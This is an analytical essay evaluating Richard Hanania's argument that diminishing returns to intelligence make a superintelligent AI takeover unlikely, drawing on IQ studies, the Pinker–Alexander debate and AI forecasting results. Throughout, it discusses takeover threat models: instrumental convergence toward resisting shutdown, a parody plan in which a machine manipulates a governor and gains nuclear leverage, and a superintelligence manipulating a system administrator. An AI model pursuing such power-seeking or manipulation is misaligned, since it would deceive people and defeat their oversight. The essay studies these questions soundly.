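# Richard Hanania's argument that intelligence is overrated as a source of power

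## What Hanania argued and how much weight it bears

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that it may well kill or disempower humanity. They argue in part that a *superintelligence*, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, would get its way against humans roughly as humans get their way against apes. Richard Hanania, a political scientist and right-wing American commentator, disputed this in the February 2023 essay *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Hanania argued that extra intelligence soon stops helping with most problems, including gaining power over humanity. In an opening note, Hanania professes low confidence, admits to being a complete novice on AI and asks readers for corrections.

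### The fear the argument answers

The essay's title refers to the *paperclip maximizer*, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Hanania's retelling, a paperclip company builds the first machine that surpasses humans in general intelligence and can increase its own intelligence. The executives tell it to maximize the number of paperclips, hoping to raise output from a million a year to perhaps two million. The machine takes the instruction literally and kills everyone, without hatred, to turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips.

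AI risk writers hold that almost any goal, not just making paperclips, gives an agent reason to seek resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, a claim known as *instrumental convergence*. A machine built to bring in advertising revenue for Facebook would have both reasons, as would one built to keep the United States the most powerful country in the world. Humans would be in the way in both cases. Hanania does not contest this part of the argument in the essay, but he disputes whether the machine could succeed.

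The expectation that a superintelligence could enslave humanity comes from treating intelligence as a single scale. Hanania assigns rough IQs of 4 to a fly, 40 to an ape, 100 to an ordinary human, 160 to a genius, and a thousand or a million to a superintelligence. Power seems to rise along the same scale. Flies can do very little, apes can hold a few square miles of forest, and humans build cities and go to the moon. The expectation extends this pattern to a superintelligence.

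The highest IQ scores in Hanania's argument are figurative, as he says. IQ is a test score that ranks a person against other people, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone at 120 outscores about nine people in ten, and about one person in thirty thousand reaches 160. A score of 1,000 would be sixty standard deviations above the mean, far higher than anyone the test could rank.

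### Two ways for returns to diminish

Returns to intelligence diminish when each gain in intelligence improves results on a problem less than the last one did, until further gains don't help at all. Hanania describes two ways this can happen.

Some problems are so easy that more intelligence doesn't help past a certain threshold. An ape can't understand that 5 x 5 = 25, and maybe a human with an IQ of 70 can't either. But if the threshold is an IQ of 95, for example, anyone above it already understands.

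Hanania argues that other problems are too hard for extra intelligence to help beyond a certain point. Asked how the United States could bring democracy to China, someone with an IQ of 120 will probably give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubts that someone with an IQ of 160 would do better still. Predicting world GDP in 2250 is the same sort of problem. His extreme example is making Xi Jinping resign as China's leader, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs, an American football team. Hanania puts the probability of that at zero for any amount of intelligence, "at least on the scales we're used to".

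The examples differ in how the chance of success changes with intelligence. For multiplication, the chance rises to 100% and levels off because there is nothing left to gain. For democracy in China, it rises a little and levels off far below 100%. For Xi and the Chiefs, it stays near zero. More intelligence eventually stops helping in all three cases, but this is reassuring about AI only when the chance of success stays low. If taking over the world were as easy as multiplication, a genius would have no advantage over anyone else, and humanity would be in worse trouble.

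Hanania claims that, in general, most problems in the universe are either too easy or too hard in this sense. Hanania thinks people miss this because they care so much about the narrow band of tasks that separate one human from another, like graduating from college, writing a great novel or making a discovery in theoretical physics. Tasks that either every human or no human can do probably outnumber the tasks in that band, though Hanania concedes that both collections seem to be infinite, which makes the comparison awkward.

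A bigger problem than the counting is that a task no human can do might still be possible for some other mind. Even the most gifted ape could not land on the moon, but humans have. If a superintelligence differs from people at all, it would differ most on tasks beyond every human, so the number of such tasks is not evidence that more intelligence would be useless for them. Hanania's qualification about familiar scales does not resolve this problem.

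### The argument in three premises

Suppose most problems really do have flat curves. That still settles nothing about any particular problem. The one at issue is *takeover*: an AI gaining lasting power over humanity, by ruling people or by removing them. To reach a conclusion about takeover, Hanania needs three premises:

1. On most problems, more intelligence soon stops helping.
2. Gaining control of humanity is a problem of the too-hard kind.
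3. An AI must gain such control in order to overpower humanity.

Hanania states the first claim outright and defends the second at length. In its defense, he imagines a machine that schemes its way up from California politics, and he points to how badly experts model whole societies. A related post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power comes more from the authority and trust that get many people to collaborate than from any individual's talent for scheming.

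Hanania's essay also depends on a third premise, which he never states, that a machine would have to govern people before it could kill them. The essay begins with a machine that has a use for people's atoms, but the path to victory it imagines for the machine is almost entirely political. Commenters attacked this premise, and Hanania soon partly conceded the point.

Hanania's argument depends mostly on premise 2, that controlling humanity is too hard for any mind. If that is true, it hardly matters how many other problems are also too hard. Premise 1 is useful mainly as a reason to expect premise 2. If extra intelligence can't solve most problems, it probably can't solve one as large as ruling the world. That is a fair starting presumption, but direct evidence about takeover would outweigh it.

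Hanania concludes that a superintelligence would understand in advance that world domination was too difficult and uncertain. It would settle for making its company more efficient, as the executives had intended. Hanania still expects AI to become very powerful and to cause all kinds of social and political issues. But if the argument is right, talented people may be wasting their time when they drop other work for the *alignment problem*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

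The machine still has the same goal, and it would turn people into paperclips if it found a way. It behaves well because it is too weak to do otherwise, so we are safe only while it stays weak and judges its own chances correctly. An AI that overestimated its abilities might try anyway and do a lot of damage before it failed.

### How Hanania's position developed

Hanania first read Bostrom and other AI risk writers around 2017, found them plausible and spent a few weeks in dread before returning to normal life. He began to doubt them in the months before the 2023 essay, after reading skeptics such as the technology writer Kevin Kelly. He then thought the biggest problem with the AI risk writers' position was that it neglected diminishing returns.

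*Richard Hanania on AGI risk*, a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, recommended the essay, largely agreed with it, and called its point Hayekian. Friedrich Hayek was an economist who argued that no central planner can gather the scattered knowledge on which an economy runs. The blogger also compared an advanced AI to a basketball player who leads the league in free throws, whereas LeBron James excels by combining many abilities, though he is not the league's best shooter or rebounder.

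Hanania next published a reply to commenters, an interview with the economist Robin Hanson, and an email exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Hanania wrote in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that the conversations with these two skeptics had shifted his views "quite a bit". One topic was the *g factor*, the statistical factor behind the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Hanania suggested that public quarrels over g had primed people to think of intelligence as one real quantity, on a scale that runs across species and on to machines. He was now questioning the line from fly to superintelligence itself. Pinker has since returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Hanania's case for diminishing returns is best read as a view from 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old.

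### One argument among eight

Hanania gave the argument a much smaller role in a later essay, *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, which pooled eight objections instead of defending just one. He argues that skeptics need only one sound argument, whichever it is, to defeat the whole case for doom. If ten arguments each had only a 20% chance of being true, the probability that at least one is true would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

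Hanania then listed eight views that "don't sound crazy" and gave them probabilities that he said were made up. The last column below is the running product of the chances that each view is wrong.

| | Argument | Chance it is true | Chance that it and all those above it are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns to intelligence diminish massively, so a smarter AI has little advantage | 25% | 75.0% |
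| 2 | Alignment turns out to be fairly trivial | 30% | 52.5% |
| 3 | AI seeks power only if someone programs it to | 25% | 39.4% |
| 4 | AI is simply benevolent, perhaps because reason and morality go together | 10% | 35.4% |
| 5 | A superintelligence finds it useful to negotiate with humans and keep them around | 10% | 31.9% |
| 6 | Superintelligent AIs check and balance one another | 10% | 28.7% |
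| 7 | AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% | 18.7% |
| 8 | People misunderstand intelligence, which is really a set of domain-specific abilities | 35% | 12.1% |

That leaves a 12% chance of doom. Hanania then assigns a 40% chance that nothing could prevent the disaster even in theory, and a 40% chance that politics would block a solution if one existed. The chance of a doom that people could prevent is therefore 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 4%.

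Hanania considers a four percent chance of extinction high enough that people should work on the problem, and is glad that some do. Hanania disagrees with those who think extinction is more likely than not, and with anyone who would frighten governments into delaying a technology that Hanania expects to be a massive boon. Hanania has nuclear power in mind as the precedent.

Hanania now gave diminishing returns, previously the biggest objection, a 25% chance of being true. Removing it (argument 1) from the list raises the chance of doom from about 12% to about 16%. Also removing argument 8, the other one about the nature of intelligence, raises it to about 25%. Together the two arguments cut the estimate in half, with argument 8 contributing more.

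### What the multiplication requires

Multiplying the chances of failure is legitimate only if the arguments are independent, meaning that learning one is false doesn't change the probability of the others. These aren't, as Hanania acknowledges. He says argument 3 looks like a subset of argument 2 and arguments 1 and 8 are "conceptually pretty close", but he didn't adjust the total. If argument 3 can be true only when argument 2 is, and argument 1 only when argument 8 is, the total can be corrected by leaving arguments 3 and 1 out of the product, because they add nothing to the other six.

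| Assumption | Chance of doom | Chance of preventable doom |
|---|---|---|
| All eight independent, as Hanania calculates | 12% | 4% |
| Without argument 1 | 16% | 6% |
| Argument 3 inside 2, argument 1 inside 8 | 22% | 8% |
| Without arguments 1 and 8 | 25% | 9% |
| Complete overlap: no argument is true unless 7 and 8 both are | 65% | 23% |

If we take Hanania's own admissions literally, the estimate nearly doubles. The last row is an upper limit that nobody believes. At the other extreme, if the arguments mostly held in separate circumstances, at least one could hold in every case, which would leave no chance of doom. Hanania's eight probabilities are therefore compatible with any chance of doom from 0 to 65%, and the 12% comes as much from assuming the arguments are independent as from the probabilities themselves.

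Hanania's defense is that there are more ways to split arguments than to merge them. If we listed each way that researchers might solve alignment and gave each a probability, the case for doom would look weaker. But splitting an argument should not change its total. If alignment has a 30% chance of being trivial, then the separate ways it could be trivial must have a combined probability of 30%. If the total grows as the list gets longer, either the first number was too low or the new ones are too high, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic alone.

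Each argument must also be enough on its own to prevent doom, and some aren't. Hanania writes of argument 6 that AIs checking one another could create dangers for humanity as well as opportunities. Massive diminishing returns (argument 1) would protect humanity only if they apply to takeover and the AI has no easier way to win, so the argument still depends on premises 2 and 3. A 25% chance that returns diminish therefore means less than a 25% chance that they keep humanity safe. On the other hand, the calculation treats doom as certain if all eight arguments fail, while Hanania expects that other arguments, not yet thought of, would lower the probability of doom.

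Argument 7 is much weaker now because AI research has not stagnated since 2023. Giving the argument no weight raises the 12% to about 19%, before any other correction.

One reader of Hanania's essay objected that the same method can be used to argue that doom is likely. If AI could kill everyone in several ways, each with a modest probability, survival requires all of them to fail. Ten independent routes at 10% each would make doom 65% likely. The two calculations have the same form but give conflicting answers, so at least one must be wrong.

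The two lists are not independent of each other. If returns to intelligence diminish so sharply that a superintelligence has no great advantage, most of the routes to doom close together. If one of the routes is plainly open, the arguments for safety that depend on its being closed must be less likely to hold than they looked. Anyone using either list has to ask how probable each item is given the others, and that takes knowledge of the subject. Hanania puts the burden of proof on the side with the elaborate story, which has to show that the story is plausible. He argues that it is hard to think of many technologies that people took up voluntarily and that left the world worse off in the long run. AI risk writers would reply that those technologies were tools, and that no earlier tool could outthink the people using it. The two sides already disagree about whether that difference matters.

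So the calculation can't establish how much comfort to take from diminishing returns, because its result depends on the probability a reader assigns to that argument. If the other seven numbers stay the same, a reader who thinks the argument is 90% likely to be sound gets a chance of doom below 2%, while one who thinks it is 5% likely gets about 15%.

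## Whether higher intelligence stops paying off

Premise 1 is that more intelligence soon stops helping on most problems. In Hanania's example of democracy in China, going from an IQ of 80 to 120 helps, but going from 120 to 160 may not. IQ scores only rank people, so the two forty-point gaps may not be equal increases in intelligence, and the example can't show that an equal increase helps less the second time.

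To set the IQ scale, test makers give the test to a large sample, rank the results, and fit the ranking to a bell curve, on which 160 is four standard deviations above the mean. Because the scores come from a ranking, the step from 120 to 160 could be a bigger or smaller gain in ability than the step from 80 to 120, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't tell us how many seconds separated the runners. The ranking also can't reach Hanania's figurative IQ of a thousand, since the top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195.

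If a scale only ranks people, we can stretch or squeeze it as we like, so a curve that bends downward on one version of the scale can bend upward on another, but a flat stretch stays flat on every version. Researchers can therefore use IQ scores to test premise 1 only if it means that there is a plateau, a score above which being smarter brings no further benefit.

### Studies of very intelligent people

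In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked for a level of ability above which more stopped helping, and found none. They used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, and compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. If the benefits had leveled off, a curve should have fitted the data better than a straight line. It almost never did, and on average a curve explained only another 0.1% of the variation.

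The linear relationships were often weak, though, with ability explaining between almost none and about a quarter of the variation. A sample of that size should also contain only one or two people with an IQ of 160, which is too few to settle Hanania's comparison of 120 with 160.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth comes closer. The psychologist Julian Stanley began it in 1971 by giving the SAT, a college entrance exam, to children of about 12 or 13, and researchers have followed them for decades. The exam is hard enough at that age to distinguish very able children from extraordinary ones. Within the top 1%, which starts at an IQ of roughly 135, those who scored in the highest quarter later earned more doctorates, published more scientific work and registered more patents than those in the lowest quarter. In science, at least, greater ability seems to keep helping well past an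 IQ of 120.

Swedish data seem to show the opposite. In *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol matched the wages of 59,000 men to their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay.

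But this study compares the ability of men at different pay levels, whereas premise 1 is about how well people do at different levels of ability. Suppose every extra point of ability adds a little to a man's expected pay, while luck or family connections occasionally add a fortune. The very highest earners would then mostly be lucky or well-connected men with good but unremarkable scores, even though more ability always raised expected pay. The finding still helps Hanania in another way, because if the highest earners are not especially brilliant, something other than brilliance got most of them there.

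The best human evidence for Hanania's argument is about leadership. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), by John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton, compared the IQs of 379 middle managers with other people's ratings of their leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. Simonton had predicted a peak near that level decades earlier, on the theory that people struggle to follow a leader who is much smarter than they are. The ratings measure how managers came across rather than what their teams achieved, but success in politics also depends heavily on how a person comes across.

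These studies provide little evidence about minds outside the human range, because everyone in them had a human brain, running at human speed, and one lifetime to use it. Extending either the straight line or the leadership curve to a superintelligence is a guess. The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry also points out, in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, that the tests miss most of the varieties of intelligence listed by an earlier philosopher, Gilbert Ryle. Ryle's list includes "cunning", "prudent" and "judicious", qualities that a would-be ruler might need more than skill at number puzzles.

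### Whether humans are near the top

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and political blogger who favors monarchy, makes a stronger claim than Hanania. In *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, an essay on his blog Gray Mirror, he argues that returns to intelligence diminish and places the smartest living people "close to the top of this curve". He expects an infinite intelligence to be much more useful than they are, but nowhere near able to take over the world.

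One of Yarvin's two arguments is that other people's minds limit what a clever mind can get them to do. Yarvin cites a rule from military theory that a commander's IQ should be no more than about 15 points above the subordinates', which fits the leadership study. Yarvin concedes that a superintelligence would be clever enough to speak plainly, but argues that it could then say only what people understand. Yarvin imagines it trying to manipulate a system administrator, who would ignore any message that looks weird or comes through an untrusted channel. Which messages would work depends on the administrator's psychology, no matter how intelligent the sender is.

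That's true, but a limited set of options can leave a lot of room for skill. Chess rules limit both sides' moves, and computers still beat every human. Yarvin would need to show that clever humans already find the best messages an administrator would accept, and he doesn't try to in the essay.

Yarvin's other argument is about ignorance, and uses an example from the physicist Richard Feynman. People are asked how long the Emperor of China's nose is, but none of them has seen it. A very smart AI could study the emperor's DNA and portraits of his relatives, and might guess better than any human. But the emperor's doctor could measure the nose with calipers and would always be more accurate. I think this is the best argument for premise 1, because it gives a reason why extra intelligence would help less and less, which is that reasoning can't fully replace a missing measurement. The AI could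 still try to get the measurement, though.

Yarvin adds that intelligence is only a way of finding patterns, and that few patterns remain for anything smarter than a very smart human to find. Readers gave good counterexamples. One cited Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of free software that left millions of systems open to attack. The code was public, but the flaw went unreported for years. The same reader noted that humanity went thousands of years without inventing the logarithm, which, like finding the flaw, required no new data.

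Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known AI risk writers, mocked this sort of confidence in a 2025 dialogue, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Its Mr. Humman is a small-town chess player who considers himself top-tier and can't accept that anyone could be vastly better. The joke is that someone who has met only weaker players knows very little about how much better players can get. One reader complained that nobody influential reasons like Mr. Humman, but Yarvin's essay comes fairly close.

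Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, argue in *The Problem* (2025) that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level. They note that when people automate a mental task, the machine usually ends up far better at it than humans. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning against the worst professionals to never losing to the best. If human professionals had been near the limit of possible skill, AI should have stalled around their level.

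Hanania answered this in the 2023 essay by arguing that a computer can practice a board game perfectly because a simulation of the game is the game itself, while nobody can build such a simulation of the world. So Go is a counterexample to Yarvin's general claim about human minds, but it doesn't show which other problems resemble Go.

Hanania and AI risk writers both think the range of human intelligence is narrow. Hanania infers that few problems fall within it, while AI risk writers infer that a machine can pass through it quickly and keep going. Both inferences can be true. The two sides disagree about whether many useful problems lie just above the human range, and studying humans cannot settle that.

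### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

All of this assumes that one mind can be more intelligent than another overall. For humans, the evidence is the g factor. Psychologists give many people a mix of tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and mentally rotating shapes, then use a statistical procedure to extract the single dimension that best accounts for the correlations between test scores. The intelligence researcher Richard Haier says on his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that almost all researchers in the field use g.

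But g summarizes differences between people. That doesn't mean each brain contains a quantity of some general power, or that the scale extends to other kinds of mind. People who run fast also tend to jump far, so we could calculate a general athletic factor, but it would be no use for comparing a human with a fish. Hanania's remark to Pinker about quarrels over g reflects this worry. Hanania thinks the usual objections to g are ridiculous, but he suggests that people who got used to defending it among humans then applied it too broadly.

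In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation hosted by Walker, Pinker called intelligence "a gadget", an algorithm that solves certain problems in certain environments and may fail at others. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted a harsher passage from Pinker's exchange with Hanania, in which Pinker blames long chains of dubious assumptions on a community that "distinguishes itself by raw brainpower". Pinker's criticism may explain why some people overrate intelligence, but it isn't evidence that they do.

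Pinker's view weakens the idea of a single line from fly to superintelligence, but it also creates a problem for premise 1, because a curve of returns to intelligence requires intelligence to be a single quantity. If there are only separate abilities, we have to ask which ones an AI has and how much each would help with a particular problem, and there's no reason to expect the same answer every time. A dangerous AI also wouldn't have to be good at everything. One that was superhuman at breaking into computers but hopeless at poetry could still do enormous harm.

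Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, has argued with Pinker about this for years. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalls an email debate in which Pinker's side was more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and Alexander's side by its abilities. GPT-3 failed, for example, to work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, but Pinker was doubtful. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker admitted that his intuitions about what large networks could do had already proved wrong, but denied that the networks were on a path to omniscience. In February 2023, the month of Hanania's essay, Pinker told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that ChatGPT couldn't say whether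 Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., was alive at noon.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined on the grounds that such debates are a spectator sport, and made the case in writing instead. Pinker argued that AI risk writers treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to an omniscient machine. On Pinker's account, any real intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

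Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that there is reason to worry about AI even without a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument for expecting it to stop just short of human ability, or at any other particular level.

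Alexander also defends the idea of a common scale of intelligence. He writes that researchers have found something like g in rats and across primate species, and that chimpanzees are smarter than mice. AI models show the same pattern from one generation to the next. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

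The animal evidence is weaker than Alexander suggests. One of the studies he cites, by Evan MacLean and colleagues, compared 36 species on two tests of self-control, and two tests are too few to establish a general factor. The evidence from AI models is stronger and more relevant. Their abilities have largely risen together, though they didn't have to. That makes "more intelligent" a useful description of the newer models, even if Pinker is right about what goes on inside them.

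Still, Alexander is mostly talking about how intelligent AI becomes as developers keep improving it, while Hanania is mostly talking about how much an AI can achieve with a given level of intelligence. AI could keep getting smarter for decades and still have no chance of making Xi Jinping a cornerback. Alexander's evidence counts against premise 1 only where newer models solve problems that older ones couldn't.

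Pinker answered in November at much greater length. He opened with a scenario, co-written by Alexander, in which an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. Soon afterwards Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, gave Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir", and asked of Alexander's superhuman machine, "Smarter at what?" That is a fair question, and by late 2026 one answer was mathematics.

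### Problems that no human had solved

Hanania claims that few tasks lie between those every human can do and those no human can. Mathematics is a good place to check this because mathematicians keep track of what nobody has proved, and a correct proof is hard to dispute.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, among points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By October another internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Alexander. In November a proof found with the help of AI settled the Riemann hypothesis,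 an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

All three problems had been too hard for the people who tried them, but more intelligence did help. A year earlier, they would have counted as things no human can do, so in Hanania's scheme they would have looked like problems on which more intelligence is useless. They are even stronger evidence against Yarvin's claim that few patterns remain above the level of a very smart human, since generations of very smart humans had looked for these without finding them.

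But we can't generalize from three solved problems to most problems in the universe, and mathematics also has cases that support Hanania. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever, so no amount of intelligence will produce one that can. It's also unclear how much of the AI systems' success came from better thinking, and how much from having read more and tried more approaches than any person could. If it was mostly the latter, the results are weaker evidence about returns to intelligence, although the systems would still have an advantage over people.

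So premise 1 may still be true of most problems, but the fact that no human has solved a problem is now a poor reason to think it can't be solved. Premise 1 therefore gives much less support to premise 2, the claim that controlling humanity is too hard for any mind.

The proofs are not evidence against premise 2 itself. Everything needed to prove a theorem is available in advance, so Yarvin's problem of the emperor's nose doesn't arise. A failed attempt uses little more than computing time, and mathematicians can check a finished proof without letting the AI act on anything. An AI trying to take over a country would need facts that nobody has collected. People would also change their behavior once they noticed what it was doing, and they might switch it off after its first mistake.

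## Whether a smarter mind could plan its way to political control

Hanania's premise 2 is that controlling humanity is too hard for any mind. He defends it with a parody of how a paperclip maximizer might get from a computer in Silicon Valley to ruling the world. The machine starts with California. It picks a woman the governor will fall for, adjusts her Instagram feed until she is obsessed with subsidies for Paperclip Maximizer Co., and sends a fake invitation to a party where the two will meet. The state then subsidizes the company. Next the machine needs the rural states, which have disproportionate power in the Senate, so it has California build a hologram of a super-Trump to win over Appalachia. Once it controls the federal government, it can threaten everyone else with nuclear weapons.

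The plan is absurd because each step depends on guessing how particular people will react. A plan with twenty such steps, each 90% likely to work, would succeed about 12% of the time. But a machine that could change its plan after a failure would do better, and some real careers would have sounded just as absurd in advance. Volodymyr Zelensky was a comedian who played the president of Ukraine on television before he won the real election. Hanania's serious argument is that the machine has no good way to find a plan that works.

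### Simulating the world

Hanania rightly dismisses, almost without argument, the idea that a machine could learn the laws of physics and work out from them what people will do. A prediction also needs a starting state, and nobody can measure the one required here. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, estimate that simulating one human brain this way would require the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the brain's surroundings.

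The machine might build a model of the world, like a very elaborate version of the strategy game Civilization, and play it trillions of times. But unlike a simulated board game, a model of the world can be wrong. Hanania argues that the machine could check the model only by testing it against reality, which would require the very control it is trying to get.

Hanania's point is too strong, because a machine can test predictions without political control. Weather forecasters test their models every day by waiting to see what happens. The machine would have to act to learn how people respond to something new, but it could start small. An advertiser can try a thousand messages on small groups without governing anybody. His point is much stronger for events that happen only once, like a seizure of power. Nobody can rehearse one on the actual government, and a failed attempt would put everyone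 on guard.

Hanania also doubts that anyone can model a society well enough to be useful, because human experts have done so badly. He cites the writer Philippe Lemoine on epidemic modeling. Even in hindsight, it is hard to explain why one country had more covid cases than another. Epidemiologists knew that cases rise and fall in waves, but their more precise forecasts were of little use. In international relations, scholars treat each state as a single rational actor, and Hanania wrote a book arguing that this is actively misleading.

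These failures are evidence that societies are hard to model, and an accurate simulation may be impossible. It may also be unnecessary, since nobody who ever seized a country had a good model of it. Successful revolutionaries relied on rough judgment and luck, and many others who used the same methods ended up in prison.

### Counting interactions

Hanania takes an explanation for the experts' failures from *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book by the AI entrepreneur Landgrebe and the philosopher Smith. As Hanania understands it, when the number of variables in a system grows linearly, its complexity grows exponentially, until there are too many interactions for anyone to understand. His example is a party, where three guests form 3 pairs but six guests form 15.

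The example shows quadratic growth, not exponential growth. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n people, so doubling a large party roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The growth is exponential only if we count every possible group of two or more people, which gives 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups.

| People | Pairs | Possible groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 57 |
| 30 | 435 | about 1.07 billion |
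| 300 | 44,850 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

The last number is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but a company with 300 employees isn't hopelessly unpredictable. Almost none of those groups ever meet. Interactions can also average out. We can calculate the pressure of the air in a room from its temperature and density, even though it contains something like 10²⁷ molecules. So neither count measures how hard a system is to predict.

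Landgrebe and Smith themselves make a different argument for a stronger conclusion, that human-level AI is impossible. They hold that engineers could build such an AI only by emulating the human brain in software, that this would take a mathematical model able to predict the brain's behavior, and that no such model is possible for a complex system. Hanania can't adopt their conclusion, because his essay is about what a superintelligence could do if it existed.

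Their 2026 restatement relies on the idea of a *non-ergodic* process, roughly one in which following a single history for a long time doesn't reveal the average over all possible histories. In an example they borrow from Ole Peters, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Over many rounds, a forecast based on the average would therefore be wrong for almost every player.

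On this view, real societies are harder to predict than the coin toss because they don't follow a fixed rule. Machine learning fits a model to past data, and if the future comes from a different distribution, a good fit doesn't guarantee good predictions. Such a model can still be useful, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems work for limited purposes.

In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) points out that people also use flawed approximations to deal with hurricanes and stock market crashes. A machine could cope in the same way, unless using flawed approximations doesn't count as coping, in which case humans can't cope either. Rapaport (2023) objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that the book shows only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one.

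One of Hanania's commenters used driving to make a similar point. You can drive from Los Angeles to New York without modeling the thousands of other drivers who have to avoid hitting you. You head northeast, watch the nearby cars, and correct course if you are about to crash. Hanania conceded at once, saying he had thought complexity theory was a useful way to look at the problem, "but that seems wrong now".

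He was right to retract it, though the analogy makes the machine's task look easier than it would be. Other drivers want to avoid a crash as much as you do, but people who discovered that a machine was trying to rule them would try to stop it.

### Forecasting the weather

Weather is a good test of whether a large number of interactions makes a system unpredictable. Google DeepMind's model now forecasts hurricanes three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026), an AFP story. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head for southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and that the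 storm came ashore there.

AI weather models forecast the weather while leaving out most of the interactions in the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the models work so well because they leave out this detail. Errors grow fastest in small, fast motions. A model without them can still learn their usual effect on large weather patterns, without picking up their errors.

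The researchers tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained on all the variables at the finest time steps forecast the slow ones about seven times worse than a model trained only on the slow ones at coarser steps. They found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, a real forecasting model. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward one hour at a time gave them for only 2.0 days.

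Skeptics once made an argument about weather much like Hanania's about society. AI models have since learned to forecast the weather from about 40 years of records, although one estimate had held that forecasting from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of them.

There may still be a ceiling on how far ahead a smarter mind could predict. Meteorologists have long put the limit of useful forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that figure to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, more precision always extends the forecast, but each additional five days requires halving the error in the starting measurements again.

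Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions for forecasts made by an AI model, GraphCast, and got some skill out to 33 days. They could do this only because they already knew how the weather had turned out. The limit of weather forecasting may therefore be further away than meteorologists thought, but even a forecaster with an excellent model can't reach it without the right measurements.

So far, hurricane forecasting seems to have improved steadily, with a recent jump. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) equates the extra day of hurricane warning with about a decade of progress at the pace of the last 20 years. That gain is impressive, but it is only one day. The hurricane center's specialists still have to choose among models and blend them, because a single model's predicted track can change wildly from one run to the next.

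### Forecasting people

Politics is harder to predict than weather partly because people can react to forecasts. The best evidence here comes from Metaculus, a forecasting site that sets a team of the ten best AI bots against ten professional forecasters on questions about future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score for each season, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals won.

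| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

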